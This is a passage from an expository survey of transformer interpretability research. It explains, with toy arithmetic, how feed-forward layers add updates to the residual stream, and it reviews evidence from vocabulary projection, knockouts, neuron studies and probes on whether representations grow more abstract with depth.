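# How Meaning Builds Up Across Transformer Layers Through Feed-Forward Updates

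## The residual stream, feed-forward layers and the claim to be tested

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Given some text, it produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. For each piece of the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers.

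Early layers in such models tend to respond to surface features, such as which word came last, and later layers respond more to topic and meaning. It is less clear why depth should have this effect. One influential answer starts with the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) argues that these layers work like a memory, in which each layer matches the current text against patterns from training and adds whatever is associated with those patterns. If that is right, content could grow more abstract with depth because each layer adds more associations to the running vector. This explanation, referred to here as the accumulation account, combines several claims, and separating them takes a little arithmetic.

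### The running sum

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, from a table it learned in training. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing.

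Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a "query" computed from the current token with "keys" computed from that token and the ones before it, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to combine information from those positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank". If "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention can bring in the information the model needs to interpret the word as a riverbank. The feed-forward part (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately.

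Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the rule for a single token like this, with l counting the layers:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l−1) is the token's vector as it arrives at layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and m(l) is what the feed-forward layer adds. Both additions are "updates". The starting point x(0) is the embedding. Since every layer begins from the previous total, one can substitute the rule into itself until only the embedding and the updates remain. For a model with L layers:

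x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The running vector is called the "residual stream". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the current vector as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. Many different pieces of information have to share the same few thousand numbers, and in general the total alone is not enough to work out which layer added what.

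For example, a one-layer model that represents each token with two numbers might start with the embedding (1, 0). If attention adds (0, 1) and the feed-forward layer adds (1, 2), the final vector is the sum of all three, (2, 3).

The update rule described so far leaves out normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) includes this step in the rule. In the usual design, the model normalises the copy of the vector that goes into attention, then the copy that goes into the feed-forward layer, and finally the vector that produces the output. The stream itself stays a plain sum, but the model rescales that sum before producing the output, which makes it harder to say how much one update contributed.

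In the toy case, the final vector has length 3.61 (the square root of 4 + 9). Dividing by that length gives about (0.55, 0.83), of which the embedding's share is (0.28, 0). Removing the feed-forward update changes the total to (1, 1) and its length to 1.41, so the embedding's share rises to (0.71, 0) even though the embedding itself is unchanged. Each part's share after normalisation therefore depends on all the others. This is also true in real models, although they divide by a slightly different quantity and some subtract the average first.

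*CoRect* (2026) handles this by treating normalisation as locally linear, so the output scores can be split approximately into one term per update. Another option is to hold the divisor fixed at its value from the full run, here 3.61. The shares then add up exactly, but they describe only that run and can't be used to predict what happens when a piece is removed.

Normalisation also makes an update's raw size a poor guide to its importance unless one knows how large the stream was when the update arrived. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) points out that the stream grows with depth, so an update of a given size makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total. Later layers can learn to write larger updates to compensate.

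### Feed-forward layers as memories

A feed-forward layer is itself a sum. Each neuron i has two fixed vectors, both of which the model learned in training: a key k_i, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value v_i, which is what the neuron adds when it responds. Writing x for the vector that the layer receives and leaving out minor terms,

m = Σ f(x·k_i) v_i

The product x·k_i is large when the incoming vector points the same way as the key. The function f then determines how strongly the neuron fires. The simplest common choice, ReLU, sets negative products to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of f multiplies the neuron's value vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues call this weighted value vector a "sub-update" in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). By their count, a model with 10 layers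 of 3,000 neurons each makes 30,000 sub-updates for every token, of which only a few contribute much.

The toy feed-forward layer could have two neurons, the first with key (1, 1) and value (0.5, 1), and the second with key (1, −2) and value (−1, 0). After attention has written, the stream holds (1, 1). The match with the first key is 2, so the first neuron adds twice its value, (1, 2). The match with the second key is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the second neuron adds nothing. The layer's total update is the (1, 2) from before.

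A feed-forward layer is called a memory because its formula is almost the same as that of a "neural memory", an earlier design that stores pairs of keys and values. A neural memory compares an input with every key and returns the values in proportion to how well their keys match. The two formulas, which Geva and colleagues compared in a 2020 paper, differ only in how they turn matches into weights. A neural memory uses a softmax, which makes the weights add up to one, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight on the others and the output is always a weighted average of the stored values. A feed-forward layer uses f, which doesn't constrain the sum. Hundreds of neurons can therefore fire at once, or hardly any, and the update can be large or close to zero.

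The likeness is algebraic and isn't evidence of stored knowledge, because any feed-forward layer has this form, even an untrained one with random weights. To show that the layers store knowledge, researchers have to check that the keys match recognisable patterns and that the values contain something related to them, as Geva and colleagues found for many neurons in the small models they examined.

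Many current models use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to a handful of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for any one token. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but it includes only the neurons in the chosen experts, weighted by how strongly the model selected each expert.

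### Adding is not the same as working independently

Each update in the unrolled sum can depend on earlier ones, so subtracting an update from the final total may not give the vector the model would have produced without it. In the toy model, subtracting attention's update (0, 1) from the final total leaves (2, 2). If attention had never added that update, the feed-forward layer would have received (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). Its first neuron would have fired half as strongly, and its second neuron, silent before, would have fired as well. Together they would have added (−0.5, 1), for a final vector of (0.5, 1). The two results differ because the feed-forward layer takes the sum so far as input, and its neurons' response changes slope at zero.

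In some models, this dependence begins only at the next layer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, attention and the feed-forward layer both take x(l−1) as input, so neither depends on the other's output in the same layer. Both still depend on the outputs of all earlier layers.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, takes the objection further. People often justify their tools by calling the residual stream "linear". But adding a vector v to the stream at some layer does not simply add v to the later state, because all the layers above respond non-linearly to the change. The note also points out that the state of any neural network can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. In a network without a residual stream, the latest layer gets a weight of one and all the others get zero, so the sum by itself guarantees very little. In practice,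 adding vectors to the stream often has fairly predictable effects, but that is an experimental finding about trained models and has to be established case by case.

Although each layer only adds to the stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. If one layer writes (0, 1) and a later one writes (0, −1), the stream is the same as if neither had written anything. Beckmann and Queloz write that passing through a layer only adds information, without erasing or distorting what earlier layers wrote. This is right in the sense that every earlier update remains a term in the sum, but it is too strong as a description of what later layers can read. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancellation in real models, where some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write the negative of whatever they detect. They guess that these neurons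 free up space in the crowded stream.

### Reading the stream and interfering with it

Most of the evidence about what layers do comes from a few basic tools.

The last step of a transformer scores each word in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that word's output vector. Vocabulary projection, better known as the logit lens, applies this step to a vector from the middle of the model. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary has two words, "cat" with output vector (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). The embedding gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0. The two words tie after attention, and after the feed-forward layer "dog" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2. Because the scores also add up (ignoring normalisation), one can project an update on its own. The feed-forward update adds 1 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "dog".

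The method assumes that middle layers already express their contents in the same terms as the last layer, but nothing in the design ensures this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the logit lens as setting all later updates to zero. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models of the time, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer. A sensible list of words from a vocabulary projection is decent evidence that the content is present, but a nonsensical list is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the content may be in a form that later layers still have to convert.

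Finding information in a vector does not show that the model uses it. Testing that requires intervening in the model's computation. In a knockout, researchers set an update to zero, or block one token from attending to another, and record what changes in the output or in later layers. For example, the 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues uses a knockout that removes the feed-forward updates to a single token across ten consecutive layers. If something then fails to appear, the missing updates helped produce it. The size of their contribution is harder to determine, because a knockout also changes the normalisation of everything that remains, and later layers may be responding to an input unlike any they received in training.

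*MicroLens* (2026) defines activation patching as replacing an internal vector with the corresponding one from another run. For example, one could run a model on a sentence about Iron Man and another about Batman, then copy the vector at Batman's name into the same position in the Iron Man run. If the predicted publisher changes from Marvel to DC, that vector carried the difference. Causal tracing, a related method, corrupts the input and then restores internal vectors one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. Geva and colleagues distinguish causal tracing, which finds where critical information is located, from blocking attention links, which finds where it travels.

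### Three claims in one

The accumulation account includes three claims that need different evidence. The architectural claim is that successive feed-forward layers add updates to the residual stream. The descriptive claim is that content grows more abstract with depth. The causal claim is that this happens because the updates add retrieved associations.

In a standard transformer, layers add their updates to a running total by design, so no experiment on a trained model is needed to confirm it. Some leading models have moved away from this design. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel copies of the stream. At every layer it mixes the copies, computes the layer's input as a weighted combination of them, and spreads the layer's output back over them, with weights that depend on the text. The designers require the columns of the mixing matrix to sum to one, so mixing leaves the total over all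 copies unchanged, and that total still grows by one weighted update per layer. But the weights on the updates are no longer all equal to one, and no layer simply reads the total.

Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Kimi (2026) announced in July, departs further from the plain sum. It uses the scheme from *Attention Residuals*, in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, with learned weights that vary with the input. A version of the scheme that uses fewer computing resources simply adds outputs within blocks of layers and applies the weights only between blocks. Almost all the research on how meaning builds up concerns models with the plain sum, so its findings may not all hold for models like Kimi K3.

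Testing the claim that content grows more abstract with depth requires defining "abstract" and then measuring what the stream contains at each layer. In much of this research, "abstract" means "less dependent on exact wording". In the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, for example, people sorted the patterns that activate a neuron into "shallow" ones, such as a repeated phrase, and "semantic" ones, such as a shared topic. The word more ordinarily means "more general", as "animal" is more general than "cat". A representation can become more abstract in one of these senses but not the other.

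The claim that this happens because feed-forward layers retrieve associations is causal, and it is the hardest of the claims to establish. Even a perfect record of rising abstraction would not be enough, because attention might have brought the abstract content over from other tokens, or the feed-forward layers might have produced it without retrieving anything. Beckmann and Queloz say that feed-forward layers both combine features already in the stream, as when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and recall what is associated with a feature, such as "in San Francisco". Only recall fits the accumulation account as it stands. The evidence therefore has to include interventions that remove feed-forward updates, and it has to show that the lost content came from the weights.

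Retrieving associations also does not by itself explain why a vector would become more abstract. When Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". These are associations, but Marvel, a company that publishes Iron Man comics, is no more abstract than Iron Man is. "Superhero" or "fictional character" would be more general. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual associations, like the one from "cat" to "mammal", from factual ones, like the one from Marie Curie to physics. This helps a little, since some conceptual associations lead to broader categories, but others, such as "cat" to "pointy ears", do not. A model could therefore add retrieved associations at every layer and end up with a vector that is richer but no more abstract. To explain abstraction by retrieval,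 one would also have to explain why the later associations should be more general.

### Rival accounts

Other accounts explain the same layers differently. These accounts can be compatible, since a model could retrieve facts in one range of layers and refine its prediction in another.

Under iterative inference, the residual stream contains a guess at the output from early on, and each layer adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents a version of this idea as a fundamental intuition of the field. The 2020 paper that likened feed-forward layers to memories also described the layers as gradually refining a prediction.

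Under ensemble averaging, many layers do similar work but make different errors, and the sum of their contributions is more accurate than any single one because the errors partly cancel. Extra depth would then improve accuracy without adding any new kind of content, and removing one of these layers would do little harm to the model's performance.

Under composition, later layers use the results that earlier layers added to the residual stream to compute something new, much as a person answers "Where was the director of this film born?" by first working out who the director was. Csordás and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that a deeper model only does the same computation in smaller steps.

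## What feed-forward layers write, read from their weights and outputs

The accumulation account grew out of two studies of small models. In the first, a 2020 preprint published in 2021, Geva and colleagues looked mostly at the keys of feed-forward layers. In 2022, Geva led a second team that studied the values.

### What the keys respond to

The 2020 study used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, and the researchers picked ten per layer at random, 160 in all. They ran the model on the sentences in its training data, stopping after each word, and kept the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 openings and labelled each pattern as shallow or semantic.

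They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. One key in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows that had no wording in common. A test on 1,600 keys that didn't rely on human labels also suggests that upper keys depend less on exact wording. Deleting the last word of a text changed a key's activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

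This is decent evidence that content grows more abstract with depth, at least in that it depends less on wording. It does little to explain why, since attention may have put the topic of television into the stream before the key in layer 16 matched it. The labelling was also lenient, since three texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, and only one person labelled each key.

The researchers also tested whether values predict the next word. They applied vocabulary projection to each value vector and compared its top word with the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to a peak of 3.5%, thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from picking words at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000.

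That test is strict because it counts one word in one text. The researchers took the 100 values that put the most probability on a single word, nearly all of them in layers 11 to 16, and checked 50 texts for each. For 46 of the values, the top word came next in at least one of the 50 texts. The best example they give is a value in layer 15 whose top word, "part", came next in 92% of the texts, including one that ended with "owing in large".

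### How a sub-update changes a prediction

The 2022 study reads value vectors in a way that doesn't require them to match the following word. Suppose the stream at some layer holds the vector x, and e_w is the output vector of word w. Vocabulary projection gives w the probability

p(w) = exp(e_w·x) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(e_u·x) over every word u in the vocabulary. A neuron with activation m_i and value vector v_i now adds its sub-update, m_i v_i. The score of w becomes e_w·x + e_w·m_i v_i. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the new probability is

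p′(w) = exp(e_w·x) · exp(e_w·m_i v_i) / Z′

The sub-update therefore multiplies each word's share by exp(e_w·m_i v_i), and the new divisor Z′ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The exponent is the product of e_w·v_i, which depends only on the weights, and m_i, which depends on the text but is the same for every word. When m_i is positive, a neuron ranks words by e_w·v_i whatever the text, so one can read the ranking from the weights without running the model. A negative m_i reverses the ranking.

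In the toy model from the previous section, the stream holds (1, 1) after attention, so "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 50%. The first neuron then adds (1, 2), which multiplies the probability of "cat" by e, about 2.7, and that of "dog" by e², about 7.4. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%, "dog" has 73% and "cat" has 27%. The neuron raised the scores of both words, yet "cat" lost almost half its probability. Geva and colleagues describe a positive score as raising a word's probability, but this holds only if the word's factor is above the average factor, weighted by the words' current probabilities.

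The derivation leaves out normalisation. To test whether this matters, the researchers projected each of GPT-2's value vectors with and without normalising it. The two lists of top 30 words overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap for random vectors. This suggests that the projection is a reasonable guide to which concepts a value vector contains. It is weaker evidence about the size of the vector's effect, because the model normalises the whole stream rather than each value vector separately.

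### Readable parts, unreadable totals

To find out what value vectors contain, the 2022 team took ten per layer from the same 16-layer model, called WikiLM, and from a 12-layer GPT-2. Annotators looked at the 30 top-scoring words for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top words. In WikiLM, 55.1% of the top words fitted a marked pattern, against 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were about 37% and 16%.

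People easily find patterns in a list of 30 words, even when the list comes from a random vector, but most of the patterns in the random lists had little to do with meaning. In WikiLM, the random vectors yielded only names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, 4% of the words from random vectors fitted a semantic concept, compared with 24.9% of those from real ones.

Two of the study's results complicate the accumulation account. First, interpretable concepts appeared at every depth. They covered between 40% and 70% of the top words in WikiLM's layers and between 20% and 65% in GPT-2's, and most were semantic. The keys had shallow patterns in the lower layers and semantic ones in the upper layers, but the values don't show this division. If early layers already write semantic content, the stream can't become more abstract merely because later layers store more abstract values.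 The change would have to come from how the updates add up or from which neurons fire.

A layer's whole output was also much less readable than its individual value vectors. Not counting stopwords (very common words such as "the") and punctuation, 11.8% of the top words for GPT-2's layer outputs fitted a concept, compared with 36.7% for individual value vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 19.7% and 55.1%. Stopwords and punctuation made up another third of the top words for GPT-2's layer outputs. The 2020 study similarly found that a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons.

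This matters because only the sum of the sub-updates enters the stream, so later layers never receive them separately. The sum may carry information that no list of words captures, or the readable parts may largely cancel each other out.

More recent work shows a lot of cancellation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up what each feed-forward neuron and attention channel contributed to the score of the predicted word in 18 models. The contributions against the word came to a median of seven times the net total. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) finds opposing neurons within a single layer. In the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, measured cancellation rose from 0.03 to 0.11 above the level for random changes when a selected eighth of the neurons was separated from the rest, so treating the layer as one unit had hidden most of it.

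### Promotion, suppression and depletion

A neuron can help a word become the model's prediction by raising that word's score or by lowering the scores of other words. To see which happens more, Geva et al. (2022) studied two kinds of event in WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2. In a saturation event, a feed-forward update moves the model's final prediction to the top of the ranking, where it stays through the last layer. In an elimination event, an update moves the top-ranked word down the ranking. The team used the largest such drop in each of 2,000 examples.

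For each event, they examined the ten largest sub-updates in the layer. For words that rose to the top in GPT-2, the highest score from these ten was 8.5, the lowest was −4.9 and the mean was 1.3. For words that lost the top place, the corresponding scores were 4.0, −3.6 and 0.1. WikiLM showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. So a few neurons strongly raise the word that takes the top place. The word it replaces gets no consistent push in either direction and is overtaken, as "cat" was by "dog" in the toy example. The team concluded that feed-forward updates work mainly by promoting words.

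The ten largest sub-updates typically make up about 5% of the combined size of all the sub-updates in a layer, so thousands of small ones could still be pushing words down. The finding also doesn't hold in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some of the largest sub-updates pushed the leading word down hard. The team traced these extreme scores to small groups of value vectors, less than 2% of the total, that promote either very common or very unlikely words.

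Later work gave suppression a larger role. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorts neurons by how their value vectors score the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of related words and leaves most others alone. One promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set, for example all tokens containing an opening parenthesis. In five versions of GPT-2 with different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and then suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them in the final layers. Five models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, gave largely the same result. The paper explicitly amends the 2022 claim to say that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens.

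*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also finds suppression neurons concentrated in the final layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons. The suppression neurons may delete features that earlier layers built, rule out invalid words, or reduce the model's confidence. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) repeats the count in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of the models examined, both types of neuron sit mainly in the final layers, which run only once. This suggests that these neurons help more with preparing the output than with building content.

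Most current models use gated feed-forward layers, in which a neuron has two input vectors instead of one key. Writing g_i for the extra "gate" vector, the activation is

m_i = f(x·g_i) (x·k_i)

The second factor can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector from the stream. This promotes the words at the bottom of its word list, so reading only the top would give the wrong idea of what the neuron does. Oskin found that in gated models nearly half the components that carry a prediction have negative activations.

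Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 gated models. They measured the cosine between the vectors k_i and v_i, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Neurons with a high cosine strengthen what they detect, which they call enrichment, while those with a strongly negative cosine weaken it, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. Most of these are enrichment neurons that fire only when the gate vector also matches.

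The early-middle pattern fits the accumulation account fairly well. The cosines are rarely close to 1, so a neuron usually writes something related to what it detected rather than an exact copy, such as "Dublin" after detecting "Ireland". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons produce subject enrichment, the build-up of facts about a named entity, but they had not yet tested this by removing the neurons.

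The late layers fit less well with the idea that feed-forward updates build up meaning. The enrichment neurons examined in those layers wrote the same concept they had detected. For example, one in OLMo-7B promotes "review" when the stream already leans towards "review", which strengthens an existing prediction without adding any association. Depletion neurons also don't fit, because they remove content.

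The depth pattern also depends on the type of model. In GPT-2, which has no gates, depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers. The 2020 and 2022 studies both used ungated models, so their findings about particular depths may not carry over to current models.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a layer one neuron at a time. Researchers have therefore often replaced neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping that each feature stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and these directions are the features.

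Sparse autoencoders helped less than many expected. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares feed-forward neurons with autoencoder features on the same tests. In one test, a language model describes what activates a feature, then uses that description to predict where the feature will fire in new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, ordinary neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. But neurons with random, untrained weights scored 0.68, so this test barely separates a trained layer from an untrained one. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, where neurons scored 0.75 and random ones 0.66.

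One of the paper's authors looked at 50 neurons from the Gemma layer, without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36. For autoencoder features, the count was 35 of 50. Because this author did all the labelling, the exact numbers don't mean much, but they are far from the 2020 result, in which every key had a pattern. Different standards probably explain much of the difference. In 2020, three similar texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, whereas Ye and colleagues judged whether the ten strongest texts showed a clear pattern overall.

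How clear a neuron is also depends on depth and on how strongly it fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. The copies were few in early layers but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the copies tended to reappear, while the other features mostly didn't.

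A neuron was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature at its strongest activations, but it mixed several meanings at weaker ones. The 2020 study used the 25 texts that activate each neuron most, which are the ones where its meaning looks clearest. Much of what the neuron writes in ordinary text may come from weaker activations, which this sample leaves out.

For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit whose strongest activation fell on the phrase. They found one in transcoders for 75.6% of the phrases, but among the neurons of ordinary models for almost none. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, they found such a neuron for 20.1%. Neurons in the largest current models, which are mostly mixture-of-experts models, may therefore be more specific than those in the small models that researchers usually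 study.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate a neuron's meanings using only its weights. They first observe that neurons with one known concept have very uneven scores over the vocabulary, high for a few words and close to zero for the rest. Their method turns a neuron's weight vector towards a nearby direction with more uneven scores, masks the words that stand out, and repeats this 50 times. They call the resulting directions "vocabulary channels". To test a channel, they had a language model write texts that did and didn't fit its description, then checked whether the fitting texts activated the neuron more.

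In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of the channels passed, against 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, 46% passed, against 17%. The researchers chose these layers because vocabulary projection works well there, so the results are weaker evidence about other layers, but they show that a neuron whose word list looks jumbled may contain several separate concepts. The 2022 annotators, who saw only the top 30 words, would have missed some of these.

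There are many units to interpret, whichever kind one chooses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should try neurons before learned features, but concedes that a reasonably complete account of one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What vocabulary projection misses

Early layers may not write in the terms that vocabulary projection assumes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the effect by counting the autoencoder features whose top words form a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none did in the first layers, and over half did in the last. They then compared the features with the input embeddings to see which incoming words would activate them. By that measure, many early features were coherent descriptions of the incoming word, but hardly any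 features were coherent after the first third of the model.

Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both, and its share of readable features was high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. GPT-2 also uses one matrix, so vocabulary projection can't show whether an early value vector relates to the current word or a coming one. Some of the semantic concepts that the annotators found in GPT-2's early layers may therefore be associations with the current word rather than early steps towards the prediction. The comparison is indirect, since Liu and Deng studied features of the residual stream, not value vectors.

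Oskin trained a 12-layer model on the GPT-2 design and examined what happens to early updates. The bottom two layers erase the input word from the directions that correspond to words and store it in other directions. A vector added before the second layer keeps a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the layers keeps up to eight tenths. Reading an early value vector with the output matrix therefore describes an effect that the vector mostly won't have.

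He also tested whether one could predict how strongly a neuron drives another in a later layer. When he described the lower neuron by its output words and the upper one in the terms of its own layer, there was almost no correlation (−0.02). Describing both in the upper neuron's terms gave a correlation of 0.28, which shows a link that the output words had missed.

Some updates direct attention and have no meaning in words, so a list of words would not reveal their role. Liu and Deng identified features that direct a token's attention in the next layer toward a few specific things. In the median case, removing one of these features changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a feature of similar size without this role.

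### Whether a readable weight is in use

If the top tokens for a neuron's value vector are clearly drinks, the neuron could promote drinks. Whether it does depends on how often it fires, whether other neurons cancel its effect, and what later layers do with the result.

There is good evidence that readable directions have the expected effect when they are active. In 2022, Geva and colleagues chose ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top words included "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3, a fairly high value. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten vectors picked by an automatic toxicity scorer lowered the share only to 52.7%, so it mattered which concepts the vectors contained. Because the researchers set the activations themselves, the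 experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 normally relies on these vectors to write politely.

Liu and Deng removed features that were already active, which is closer to normal use. For each readable feature, they took the text that activated it most and compared the effect of removing that feature with the effect of removing an unreadable feature of matching size. Removing the readable feature changed the score of its top word more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The tests used only the text that activated each readable feature most, so they don't measure how much these features matter on other text.

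Weights alone are a weaker guide. In Oskin's model, a component's output weights narrowed down the word it was helping to predict no further than about a seventh of the vocabulary, which would be about 7,000 words in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. A component's contribution to predictions depended about equally on its weights and on when it fired, and a value vector doesn't show when a component fires.

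## Whether representations become more abstract with depth

Geva and colleagues found semantic keys in the upper layers, but these are only indirect evidence that the residual stream itself becomes more abstract. Researchers have since measured the stream in several ways, and their conclusions depend partly on what they count as abstract.

### What counts as abstract

Linguists traditionally analyse a sentence in steps, from grammar (syntax) to meaning (semantics). By that standard, a layer that represents who did what to whom is more abstract than one that represents which words are nouns. Another definition is based on how many things the content involves. "Apples are edible" is about one item, "organs are found in churches" relates two, and "a seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken" compares two relations. A representation can also count as abstract if it stays the same when the wording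 or the language changes, or if it is useful for tasks and data that were not part of the model's training.

The same vector can rank high under one of these definitions and low under another. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. A vector that encodes only this pattern is independent of wording and relates four items, but it ranks near the bottom of the scale from syntax to semantics because it encodes nothing about cats or pigs. A vector that encodes "fruit" when the model reads "apple" is more general than the word itself, but it ranks low if abstraction means relating several things, because it describes a single item.

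### What a probe can show

Most of the measurements use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a layer represents edibility, for example, they run the model on the names of a few hundred objects, save the vector x at that layer for each one, and label each object as edible or not. They fit a direction w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for the edible objects and negative for the others, then test this rule on objects left out of the fitting. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

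High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can extract the property from the vector, but not that the model uses it. If the vector's first number is positive for every edible object and negative for every other object, a probe can identify edible objects perfectly. But if no later layer uses that number, the property it encodes has no effect on the output.

Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The embedding of "apple" already determines whether the object is edible, in the sense that a lookup table could give the answer. Layers differ in how easily a rule fitted to other objects classifies apples correctly. Accuracy peaks at the layer where a property is easiest for the probe to extract, and a later fall doesn't necessarily mean the model has discarded it.

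### From BERT to Llama

The best-known evidence that layers handle linguistic tasks in a certain order comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find which layers help with which task. From earlier to later layers, the tasks followed the order older language software performed them: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, the roles that people and things play in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

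Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this result in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found no conclusive support for such a clean separation. When they also considered token positions, stages of training and random starting weights, they found regularities stronger than those tied to depth.

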